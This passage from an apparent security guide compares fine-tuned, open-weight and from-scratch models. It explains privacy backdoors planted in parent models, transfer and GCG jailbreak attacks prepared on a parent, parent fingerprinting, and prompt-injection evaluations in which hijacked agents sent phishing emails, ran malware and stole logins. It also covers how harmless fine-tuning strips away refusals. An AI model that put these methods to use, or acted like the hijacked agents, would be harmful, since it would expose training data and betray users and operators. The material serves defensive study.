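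Wen and colleagues studied an attacker who already holds particular records and wants to know whether the victim trained on them. The attacker first makes the parent model memorise those records. If the victim's data contains one of them, fine-tuning reinforces the memory; otherwise, the memory fades. In a test on a small language model with invented personal details, the attack raised the true-positive rate from 4.9% to 87.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. With LoRA, the rate rose from 2.0% to 32.6%. The model's loss on ordinary text after fine-tuning was the same as with an honest parent, so quality tests would not have revealed the attack. But the researchers put each invented record into the training data ten times, which made memorisation easier.

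The most damaging version recovers whole records. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors* (a separate paper with the same main title), built what they call data traps. A trap is a neuron that computes h = max(0, w·x + b), with w and b set so that very few inputs activate it. When a private record x does activate it, the gradients for w and b are g·x and g, where g measures how strongly the loss responds to h. One training step of size η therefore changes the neuron's weights as follows:

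change in w = −η·g·x  
change in b = −η·g

Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives x, the private record. The attacker knows the original values of w and b, so they only need to read the final ones. Later training steps could overwrite the record. Feng and Tramèr prevented this by making g large and positive, so the step that stores the record also pushes the neuron below zero for every later input. The neuron then stays off and keeps the record until training ends.

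Feng and Tramèr used this method to recover recognisable images from a vision model and nearly perfect sentences from BERT. The attacker needed the finished weights, and the victim had to fine-tune the whole model for a classification task. Feng and Tramèr left LoRA for later work. The backdoors also reduced the models' accuracy. With only query access, an attacker could use a similar backdoor to tell with certainty whether a chosen record was in the training data, but could reconstruct whole records only from simple networks.

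None of these papers reports finding such a model in real-world use. A team can avoid most of the risk by getting the parent model from its original maker and checking the hash or signature. Training from scratch removes the risk completely.

### Differential privacy

Adapters and duplicate removal reduce the leakage that known attacks can detect. So does dropout, which switches off random parts of a network at each training step. In tests by Ran and colleagues, a 95% dropout rate reduced the best attack AUC by up to 0.154 and did little harm to the model. But later attacks may detect more. Ilić and colleagues' attack identified 82.6% of the training passages of a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 model, while the strongest earlier attack they tried identified 31.4%.

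Differential privacy limits every attack on the finished model, including those that nobody has invented yet. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. It is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. A membership-inference attack's true-positive rate therefore can't exceed e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. At a 1% false-positive rate and with negligible δ, the limit is 1.05% for ε = 0.05, 2.7% for ε = 1 and 7.4% for ε = 2. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the definition allows an attack to catch nearly every member.

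Developers usually achieve this with DP-SGD, a modified version of ordinary training:

1. Compute the gradient for each example in the batch separately.
2. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1 and a gradient has length 5, divide it by 5. This limits how far any one record can move the weights.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, then add random noise with standard deviation σC to every weight's total.
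4. Update the weights with the noisy result, and keep an account of how much of the privacy budget ε the training has used so far.

Both clipping and noise reduce accuracy. Clipping mostly affects unusual examples, which have the largest gradients, so the model learns least about rare cases. The total noise grows with the number of trained weights. Suppose C and σ are both 1 and a batch has 1,000 examples. The sum of the clipped gradients then has a length of at most 1,000, while the noise has a length of about √d for d trained weights. That is about 31,600 for a billion weights, but 256 for the 65,536 weights in a single LoRA block like the one described earlier. Much of the noise points in directions that barely affect the output, so these lengths exaggerate the damage, but they show why private training needs very large batches, and therefore more data and computing power.

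Many developers accept a large ε because real attacks usually extract much less than the theoretical maximum. This is risky if the parent model comes from an untrusted source. Feng and Tramèr designed a backdoor that brought the measured leakage close to that maximum. They conclude that ε values above 8, which a real product has used, are unsafe when the parent model is untrusted.

Even a very small ε does not protect everything people consider private. Liu and colleagues report extracting three email addresses from a model fine-tuned with ε = 0.05, after tampering with the parent model and using a version of the dataset with the sensitive details removed. They extracted none with an untampered parent. This need not contradict the privacy guarantee, which covers one record at a time. The guarantee is therefore weaker for an address that appears in many emails, and it does not stop anyone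 from working out an address from a colleague's name and the company's usual format.

### Public pre-training and private fine-tuning

Starting from a pre-trained model makes it much easier to train with differential privacy. The model has already learned grammar and general knowledge from data that the developer treats as public, and that learning uses none of the privacy budget. Private training then needs fewer steps and can be limited to a small adapter, which reduces the total noise.

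Yu and colleagues showed in 2021 that fine-tuning with differential privacy can reduce accuracy only modestly. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-Large to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and with ε = 6.7 it was right 87.8% of the time, against 90.2% without privacy. However, an ε of 6.7 is a weak formal guarantee, and results on other tasks are less encouraging. Ran and colleagues tested differential privacy as a defence for Llama-2 adapters and found that, unlike dropout, it could not reduce the risk while keeping the model useful.

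In a 2024 position paper, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini objected to pre-training a model on public web data and then fine-tuning it privately. They questioned whether text should count as public just because a crawler can reach it. Someone may have posted a phone number for a few friends, or a stranger may have leaked it. If a model memorised that number in pre-training, calling it "private" after private fine-tuning is misleading. They also pointed out that standard tests resemble web data, so public pre-training may help less in a field such as medicine, where the web contains few comparable records. And the most capable models are often too large for users to run themselves, so they may have to send their private data to a supplier to use a "private" model.

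These objections matter for the people in the pre-training data, who have no privacy guarantee. The guarantee for the fine-tuning data holds whatever the parent model contains. A hospital can therefore reasonably use private fine-tuning to protect its own patients, as long as it does not claim that the whole model is private.

A developer can limit leaks of training data by training a model from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with one billion weights that Google trained this way, on the same mixture of data as its Gemma 2 models. Google states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A fact that appears in only one sequence is therefore well protected, but the guarantee is weaker for a fact that appears in many. For ten sequences, the simplest bound gives ε = 20, which guarantees very little.

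Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma much less capable. Google compared its abilities with those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. It is probably too weak for a demanding chatbot, but it may be good enough for sorting messages or filling in forms. A team can also fine-tune it with differential privacy, so that both the pre-training data and the team's own data have a privacy guarantee.

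### Looking data up instead of training on it

A team can often keep private data out of a model's weights by using retrieval. The team stores its documents in a database, and a search program finds the passages relevant to each question and adds them to the prompt. The model uses them to answer but keeps nothing in its weights. This works with an unchanged model, hosted or open-weight.

Retrieval makes it much easier than fine-tuning to delete records and control who can access them. If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital can delete the record from the database, and the model will no longer receive it. After fine-tuning, the hospital would have to retrain the model without the record to be sure of removing its influence. When a nurse asks a question, a retrieval system can search only the records that the nurse may read, while a fine-tuned model has one set of weights for everyone.

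Retrieval moves the risk of a leak from the weights to the search and the prompt. The prompt contains each retrieved passage word for word, so a user can ask the model to repeat it. If the search program can access everything and the only safeguard is an instruction telling the model to keep secrets, one successful prompt injection can reveal another patient's file in full. The permission check therefore has to happen before the search returns its results. If the model is hosted, the supplier receives the retrieved passages along with the question.

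The search index needs as much protection as the documents. Many systems search by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each passage. In 2023, Morris and colleagues reconstructed 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings, so an intruder who copies only the index may obtain much of what the documents contain.

Retrieval suits facts that change or that only some users may see, such as a patient's medication. It is less useful for teaching a model a style or specialised skill, which usually requires fine-tuning. A hospital that needs both can fine-tune an adapter on invented or carefully anonymised notes to teach the format of a good summary, and retrieve the real notes only when an authorised doctor asks for them.

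## Attacks prepared on a shared parent model

A team that fine-tunes an open-weight model can keep its weights private, but anyone can download the parent model and use it to prepare a transfer attack. A model trained from scratch has no parent to download, and the supplier of a hosted model keeps the weights. A team that uses an open-weight model unchanged is the most exposed, because the attacker can download the target itself.

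### How the attack works

A transfer attack on a fine-tuned model has four steps:

1. The attacker learns or guesses which parent the team started from.
2. They download the parent to use as a surrogate. They may also fine-tune copies of it on their own data, to see which attacks survive fine-tuning.
3. They work out an input that fools the surrogate, trying as many versions as they like on their own machine.
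4. They send the finished input to the team's model.

The team may see only one query, so rate limits and monitoring for unusual usage patterns will do little to stop the attack.

For images, the third step usually relies on gradients. The simplest method, called the fast gradient sign method, uses this formula:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and θ is the surrogate's weights. Each entry of the gradient ∇ₓL measures how much the loss would rise if the corresponding value in the image rose slightly. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If the gradient's entries average 0.001 in size and ε is 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss rises by about 1.5. That cuts the probability of the correct label to less than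 a quarter of what it was, although no value has changed by more than 1% of the scale. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger method, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

The attacker can compute this gradient only for the surrogate. On the target, the same alteration changes the loss by about

ε · g_target · sign(g_surrogate)

where each g is a model's gradient, and the second dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the gradients are the same, every term is positive and the attack works as well as it would with the target's own weights. If they are unrelated, the positive and negative terms roughly cancel.

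A fine-tuned model's gradient often resembles its parent's because the two compute similar features, the values that the lower layers pass to the upper ones. The gradient combines how the features change with each pixel and how the loss changes with each feature. If the team leaves the lower layers unchanged, the first part is identical in both models. The second can still be very different, because the team has usually added a new output layer with its own labels.

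### Imitating another image's features

An attacker can avoid the problem of different labels by ignoring the output layer and working on the features. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, gave an early demonstration. Suppose the attacker wants a face-recognition system to mistake one person for another. Let T(x) be the features that the parent computes for image x. The attacker starts from a photo x of the first person and a photo t of the second, and looks for an altered image x′ that solves

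minimise ‖T(x′) − T(t)‖, while keeping the visible difference between x′ and x below a limit P

If T(x′) and T(t) were exactly equal, the upper layers would receive the same input for both images and produce the same output, regardless of how the team had trained those layers. In practice the match is imperfect, because the attacker can alter the image only slightly.

Wang and colleagues took a face-recognition model trained on 2.6 million images and retrained its last layer to recognise 65 other people. For each of 1,000 random pairs of photos, they then altered one photo to make the model mistake it for the person in the other. The model identified the altered photo as the chosen person 92.6% of the time and misidentified the real person every time. Each altered photo took about two minutes to prepare on a single graphics card, and the researchers could not see the changes.

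The attack was less successful when the developer had retrained more of the model. With the first ten of 16 layers frozen, a traffic-sign classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 43.7% of attempts. A flower classifier with every layer retrained did so in 1.1%, though it gave a wrong label of any kind in 37.25%. The two tests also used different tasks and parent models, so retraining may not explain the whole difference.

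Retraining every layer also does not guarantee that the weights will change much. When Wang and colleagues followed a PyTorch tutorial that retrained every layer briefly with a low learning rate, the attack succeeded 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% when they retrained only the last layer. That model only had to tell ants from bees, so any wrong answer was the one the attacker had chosen. The 87.4% is therefore more fairly compared with the flower classifier's 37.25%, which is still much lower.

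An ordinary attack on the parent's own output layer fooled the fine-tuned models less than 0.3% of the time. A team that tests a model only with this kind of attack could wrongly conclude that the model is safe from transfer attacks.

Two papers from 2020 extended the method. *Headless Horseman* describes an attack that works without the target's output layer or any knowledge of its labels. The attack cut the accuracy of a small image classifier by over 40%. *Renofeation* reports that an attack designed for models with a retrained last layer also fooled models whose developers had fine-tuned every layer. Models trained from random starting weights were much more robust to it, but often much less accurate.

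Many teams have too little data to retrain more layers. When Wang and colleagues cut the face dataset from 90 to 50 photos per person, retraining only the last layer still gave 97.69% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 19.1% when they unfroze two more layers. With ten photos per person, a model trained from scratch did little better than guessing. Teams with the least data are therefore the most likely to keep the parent's features almost unchanged.

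### Language models with a common parent

Attackers search for text that works against a language model because they cannot change a word by a small amount, as they could a number. A common method, GCG, appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and repeatedly replaces tokens in that string to make the model more likely to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". It uses gradients to find promising replacements.

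In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether strings prepared on a parent model also work on models fine-tuned from it. They fine-tuned each of eight open-weight chat models, with 7 to 13 billion weights, on five ordinary tasks, such as following instructions, writing code and solving maths problems. The attacker had the parent's weights but could not query the fine-tuned model while preparing the attack. An attempt counted as a success only if the prompt worked on both the parent and the fine-tuned model.

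Against models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, plain GCG prompts prepared on the parent succeeded 24.4% of the time, compared with 47.4% for an attacker who had the fine-tuned weights. Tan and colleagues then designed a stronger attack. The attacker fine-tunes several copies of the parent on other tasks and records which prompts still work on them. The attacker then trains a simple classifier to predict this from the parent's activations, and searches for prompts that the classifier rates highly. Average success rates rose to between 62.6% and 89.0%, depending on the parent.

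Adapters gave no protection. On one instruction-following task, attack success rates were 66–85% for models with LoRA adapters and 62–83% for models with ordinary fine-tuning. Further training on human preferences lowered the range to 54–76%.

Some of these prompts may have worked partly because fine-tuning had weakened the models' safety training. The cross-tests suggest that a shared parent helps but is not essential. Prompts usually worked best on models fine-tuned from the parent they were prepared on, but their success rate on models with a different parent was often above 60%. Prompts prepared on Qwen-7B worked better on a model fine-tuned from DeepSeek than on one fine-tuned from Qwen-7B. *Snare* (2026) also found that strings prepared on one open-weight model could transfer to other architectures, and that those from Llama-3-8B transferred best.

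*Snare* reports almost no transfer in either direction between a model and its LoRA version, which seems to contradict the adapter results above. However, its adapters appear to be part of the paper's own defence against such strings, so they are probably very different from an adapter trained for an ordinary task. Together, the two papers suggest that an adapter can block this attack if the developer trains it to do so, but not as a side effect of training it to summarise documents.

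Larger models may be slightly harder to attack. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) found that fine-tuning could make language models easier to attack, but that larger models resisted this effect better. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, attacks succeeded 62.6% of the time on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2 and 69.6% of the time on the 7-billion-weight version, though neither model is large by current standards.

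### Fine-tuned and from-scratch models of equal accuracy

Fine-tuned models are usually more accurate than models trained from scratch on the same data, which makes their security hard to compare. In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image models from public ImageNet weights on a small dataset and trained models of the same design from scratch on a larger one. They chose the dataset sizes so that both kinds of model reached the same test accuracy.

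They attacked each finished model with 40 steps of PGD and checked before each step whether the model still gave the right label. The score is the average number of correct checks out of 40. They also ran a membership-inference attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where random guessing would identify 0.1% of training images. Each table cell gives the fine-tuned model's result first and the from-scratch model's second.

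| | Training images | Test accuracy | Correct checks out of 40 | Training images identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ResNet-18** | 1,850 / 4,000 | 67.9% / 67.7% | 1.00 / 3.58 | 0.21% / 0.05% |
| **CIFAR-10, Swin-Tiny** | 180 / 28,000 | 74.0% / 73.9% | 0.11 / 3.22 | 0.54% / 0.11% |
| **TinyImageNet, ResNet-18** | 4,700 / 20,000 | 34.9% / 34.9% | 3.64 / 14.03 | 0.67% / 0.14% |
| **PubFig83, ResNet-18** | 2,800 / 3,680 | 34.8% / 35.2% | 0.41 / 1.83 | 0.37% / 0.01% |

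CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet contain small pictures of everyday objects, and PubFig83 contains celebrities' faces. The fine-tuned model did worse on both tests in every row. It was also more sensitive to small changes in its weights, and Liu and colleagues suggest this sensitivity is linked to its fragility.

These scores show how little an image had to change before the fine-tuned model got it wrong. The PGD attack used that model's own weights, so the scores do not measure transfer from the parent. A fragile model is also an easier target for transfer attacks, but the study did not test that directly.

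The amount of training data could explain much of the gap. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 scored 18.60 with 49,000 images but 3.58 with 4,000. In another part of the study, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on 1,180 images selected as especially informative scored 1.33, close to the fine-tuned model's 1.00. A Swin-Tiny trained from scratch on 700 selected images scored 0.18, against 0.11 for the one fine-tuned on 180.

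The results on faces are the best evidence that fine-tuning itself makes a difference. A model trained from scratch on 3,000 selected faces scored 1.27, three times the score of the model fine-tuned on 2,800. But selecting images also affects the result, so this comparison, too, doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues held accuracy constant and let the amount of data vary. This is a reasonable way to isolate one kind of difference, but most teams have a fixed amount of data. A team with 2,000 labelled images needs to know how the two routes compare when both use those same images. The study does not show that such a team would get a safer model by training from scratch, and the model would probably be much less accurate.

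Some of the robustness scores are also suspiciously high. The model trained from scratch on all of TinyImageNet scored 36.93 out of 40, although ordinary training normally gives almost no protection against attacks of this strength. It classified only 59.8% of test images correctly, so a random sample could hardly have averaged more than 24 out of 40. The researchers must have tested mainly images that the model already classified correctly, and their attack may have been weak against some of the models. The scores are more useful for comparing two models than for judging how safe either is.

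The membership-inference results are all in the same direction, but the leaks are small, and much smaller than those from the fine-tuned language models described earlier. Even in the worst row, the attack identified less than 1% of the training images. The PubFig83 test set has only 830 images, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows less than one false positive, and a few faces could change the result considerably.

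ResNet-18 and Swin-Tiny are small, with roughly 11 million and 28 million weights. The study also covers language models, but that part compares ways of training a pre-trained model to reason, not the three routes. Two models trained with a simplified form of reinforcement learning did worse than a conventionally trained one on several tests:

- With slightly altered maths problems, they got about 82% right, against 89.3%.
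- A jailbreak attack succeeded on 99–100% of requests within an average of about half a search step, against 91.92% and 4.32 steps.
- After further fine-tuning on film reviews, one of them fell from 53.7 to 20.8 on a set of maths tests, while the conventional model kept most of its ability.

The privacy results were mixed, since the conventional model leaked more in one of the tests. These findings can help a team choose between two parent models, but not decide whether to train from scratch instead, because all three models started from pre-trained weights.

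### Copying a fine-tuned model

An attacker who cannot find a good surrogate can try to build one by model extraction. They may also want the copy so they can use it instead of paying for the original service.

Liu and colleagues gave the attacker 1,000 images of the same kind as the target's training data but not included in it. The attacker received the target's raw scores for every label and trained a copy with the same architecture. The copy started from random weights in one version of the attack and from the fine-tuned model's public ImageNet starting weights in the other. The table shows how often the copy and the target gave the same label to a test image.

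| | From-scratch target, random start | From-scratch target, public start | Fine-tuned target, random start | Fine-tuned target, public start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, ResNet-18** | 74.8% | 75.8% | 66.9% | 78.5% |
| **CIFAR-10, Swin-Tiny** | 44.6% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 65.1% |
| **TinyImageNet, ResNet-18** | 38.1% | 37.9% | 30.5% | 52.9% |
| **PubFig83, ResNet-18** | 35.8% | 29.9% | 18.3% | 53.3% |

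The fine-tuned models were harder to copy for an attacker who started without pre-trained weights, because 1,000 answers were not enough to recover everything the target had learned in pre-training. An attacker who started from the public weights already had most of that. If the target's weights are θ₀ + Δ, the attacker has θ₀ and only needs to approximate Δ. On PubFig83, starting from the public weights raised agreement with the target from 18.3% to 53.3%. For the from-scratch targets, the public weights made much less difference and sometimes lowered agreement.

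The copy used only 1,000 images, but it trained on newly altered versions of them in each of 100 passes, so it needed about 100,000 answers from the target. That would make extraction harder for a real attacker. A limit on queries can therefore help against it, although such a limit does little against an attack prepared on the parent. Returning only the final label, without the scores, also gives the attacker less to learn from. Extraction works on language models too when the attacker trains on their written answers, as MiniMax allegedly did with Claude's.

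Only a team with its own private weights needs to worry about extraction. A fine-tuning team has to decide how much its Δ is worth. It may be worth very little if the model sorts support emails, but a great deal if the model was trained on years of the company's own measurements.

### Parents that pass on a defence

The same inheritance can work in the team's favour. The most reliable known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. For an image model, the developer solves

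minimise over θ the average of [ the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) for any δ whose entries are all between −ε and ε ]

The inner part finds the worst alteration of each image, usually with PGD, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the error it causes. This multiplies the computation needed for training, and the model needs far more data to learn to resist the alterations. A large pre-training dataset can provide the extra data when the task dataset is small.

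In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika adversarially trained a model on a reduced-size version of ImageNet and then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. It classified 57.4% of attacked images correctly, compared with 45.8% for a model adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 alone and none for a model with ordinary training. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 96% to about 87%, with or without pre-training.

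This does not contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, whose parent and fine-tuned models had only ordinary training. Pre-training seems to make a model more robust when the developer trains for robustness, but may make it more fragile when the developer trains only for accuracy on a small dataset.

A team may not have to repeat adversarial training to get a robust model. Shafahi and colleagues reported in 2020 that if a developer freezes the layers of an adversarially trained parent and trains a new classifier on top, the new model inherits much of the parent's robustness. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the layers tends to erase it. The face-recognition attack suggests the opposite approach, because freezing the layers left that model most exposed. A team should therefore choose the parent first, since freezing its layers preserves its weaknesses as well as its defenses.

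Adversarial training also makes transfer attacks less effective. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that attacks transferred less easily between two models trained against PGD than between two ordinary ones, and less easily still when those models were larger. But the defence covers only the kinds of alteration used in training, so a model trained to ignore faint noise may still fail when someone puts a sticker on a road sign. Most popular image models have had only ordinary training, which leaves a team that wants a robust parent with far fewer to choose from.

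A team can also train its model to differ more from an ordinary parent. Wang and colleagues retrained their face-recognition model, requiring its features to differ from the parent's by a minimum amount. Altered photos then passed as the attacker's chosen person 30.87% of the time, down from 92.6%, but accuracy fell from 98.55% to 95.69% and training took about two hours instead of a few minutes. The attacker could still make the system give some wrong answer 91.45% of the time. That may be acceptable for a door lock that turns away anyone it does not recognise, but not for a car that has to read road signs.

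### Keeping the parent secret

NCSC warns that a team may make itself more vulnerable by announcing which open-source model it has fine-tuned, because attackers then know which surrogate to use. It advises teams to weigh this risk before publishing technical details, and to train marketing staff as well as engineers to recognise it.

Hiding the parent model's name helps most against attacks that depend heavily on being prepared on the right parent. In tests by Tan and colleagues, an older method that prepared its prompts on Llama-2-7B and a closely related model succeeded 40.2% of the time on models fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B, but only 1.4% of the time on those fine-tuned from Llama-3-8B. Their own attack often worked even when prepared on the wrong parent, so hiding the name would have protected against it much less. An attacker who doesn't know the parent can also prepare one prompt for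 each of the ten most popular parents and send them all.

The attacker may be able to identify the parent anyway. Wang and colleagues showed how to do this for models with only the last layer retrained. Such a model computes its scores as W·T(x) + b, where T(x) is the parent's features and W and b are the retrained layer's weights and biases. For each candidate parent, the attacker designs an image that makes all of that parent's features zero. If the candidate is the true parent, W·T(x) is zero and the scores equal b. The values in b are nearly equal, so the model gives almost the same score to every label, which it rarely does for a normal image.

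They measured this evenness with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all the values are equal. Across seven models with different parents, the coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right parent and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The attacker needed ten images for each candidate, or 70 queries in all. The method could even distinguish two versions of the same Google model released at different times.

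The fingerprint failed when the developer had retrained more of the layers, and on the model retrained to have different features. These failures matter less to the attacker because the fingerprint works on the models that are easiest to attack through their parent. A match therefore also shows which targets are worth the effort.

An attacker can identify a language model's parent in simpler ways, such as by looking at how the model splits text into tokens or what name it gives for itself. That name is unreliable, though, as GLM-5 tends to identify itself as Claude. Job advertisements, conference talks and published code may also name the parent. Sometimes the team has to disclose it, as under Meta's licence for Llama 3, which requires products that use the model to display "Built with Meta Llama 3".

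Secrecy also conflicts with supply-chain transparency, which the same NCSC document recommends. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular parent model, a hospital cannot check whether its tools are affected unless the supplier discloses which model they were fine-tuned from. Outside researchers also cannot warn a company that it has inherited a flaw if they don't know which parent model it used.

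Tan and colleagues propose a defence that lets a team keep the parent's name public. The team secretly rearranges the parent's internal units and rescales some of its weights in pairs, without changing the model's answers, and then fine-tunes this altered version. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the defence reduced the success rate of their own attack from 67–89% to 18–31%, while none of six existing defences brought it below 47%.

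The reason this works so well is not obvious. Rearranging the units should make no difference on its own, because training treats a unit the same way wherever it is. Rescaling does have an effect. If the team doubles one weight and halves its partner, their product stays the same, but the next training step changes that product by a different amount, so fine-tuning produces a different model. Yet the attack remained about as effective when the researchers varied the learning rate and the length of fine-tuning, which also change the final model. Other researchers should reproduce the result before a team relies on it.

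A sensible compromise is to name the parent in the bill of materials, give that document to customers and auditors, and leave the name out of advertising where the licence allows. This may slow a casual attacker, but the team should still assume that a determined one will identify the parent, and should test its model before release with attacks prepared on the parent.

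## Resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, before and after fine-tuning

Before release, a team should test a fine-tuned model against more than the attacks developed against its parent model, because fine-tuning can create a weakness that the parent never had. A language model that refuses nearly all harmful requests may answer most of them after training on a hundred harmless examples. This damage can be easy to repair, but the team has to test for it first.

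### What safety training adds, and who supplies it

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text of every kind, including instructions for doing harm. Safety training uses sample refusals and ratings of the model's answers to teach it which requests to decline. Some developers also show the model emails and web pages with planted instructions and train it to carry on with the user's task. The harmful knowledge mostly stays in the weights, but the model becomes less likely to use it.

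The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls such protections model-level safeguards. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) distinguishes them from system-level safeguards, such as separate classifiers that block dangerous requests.

A customer of a hosted model normally gets both safety training and filters from the supplier. A team that downloads a model gets only whatever safety training is in the weights and has to add any filters itself. It also has to choose the right version, since many developers publish a base model without safety training alongside the chat model. A team that fine-tunes a model inherits its safety training but is responsible for whatever remains of it after fine-tuning. A language model trained from scratch has no safety training until its developer provides it.

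Basic refusals take little data to train. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two open-weight chat models on 256 extra safety examples. Neither then gave an unsafe answer to any of the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a standard test set. But both models had already handled more than 90% of these requests safely, and none of the requests used a jailbreak, so a developer who trains a model from scratch and expects determined attackers has far more to do.

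### How far unchanged models differ

When a model reads outside documents and can use tools, the main danger is prompt injection through those documents, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. To measure the risk, testers build a simulated workplace, give the agent an ordinary job, hide an attacker's instruction in something it will read, and check whether the agent carries it out. CAISI's early tests used AgentDojo, an open-source framework with simulated office, travel, Slack and banking environments.

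In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives slightly different figures, 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the US models, but the gap is about the same.

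Public weights alone cannot explain that gap, because gpt-oss is an open-weight model too. CAISI, the tester, also had a political brief. It belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its evaluation responded to a presidential plan that directs it to examine Chinese models. In the announcement, the Commerce Secretary called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This political context is a good reason to look for independent confirmation, although it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

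CAISI's later results are less one-sided. In July 2026, it found that GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model, resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. CAISI had selected the most effective of 31 attacks for each combination of malicious task and place to hide the attack. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US ones. This test covered only one malicious task, so the ranking is tentative.

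GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when attacked with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten exploit-development tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

In these tests, CAISI left the suppliers' system-level safeguards on for the US models and added none to the open-weight models, so the comparison is arguably uneven. The tests fairly show what a team gets if it downloads an open-weight model and runs it unchanged, but the team could do better by adding its own filters.

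Other government evaluations in 2026 add less on this point. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro only for capability and cost. A model's willingness to help with hacking matters to a team mainly if strangers can use the team's service. It can also be useful to defenders, as Hugging Face found after the July breach.

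The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, offers some independent confirmation. Contestants attacked 24 models for the tracker in November 2026, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from Nvidia. The gap was much wider in the tracker's prompt-injection test, which gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports success rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nemotron, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan developed 12 of its tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model did worst, so the partnership does not seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favor.

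Hosted models differ widely as well. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July 2026 figures, again for up to 15 attempts, of 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison.

If attempts were independent, a 2.3% success rate within 15 attempts would mean about 0.15% per attempt, and 94.3% would mean about 17%. Real attempts are not fully independent. Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% would imply about 3% over 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%. Still, at 0.2% per email, an attacker who can get 1,000 poisoned emails in front of an agent could expect about two successes. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that in an earlier competition with more than 272,000 attacks,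 attackers succeeded against all 13 leading models tested. The paper on that competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, CAISI and CAISI's British counterpart.

Open-weight models do worse on average, but the average is a poor guide to any one model. A team should look up results for the exact version it plans to use, and give those on hijacking more weight than those on jailbreaks if the model will read outside material.

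### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's safety training even when the data is harmless. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a general collection of harmless instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer rose from about 5% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from under 1% to 16% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents and removed most of its refusals.

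Guo and colleagues repeated the harmless fine-tuning experiment on newer models. The table shows the share of HEx-PHI requests that received an unsafe answer before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca.

| | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B, all weights** | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
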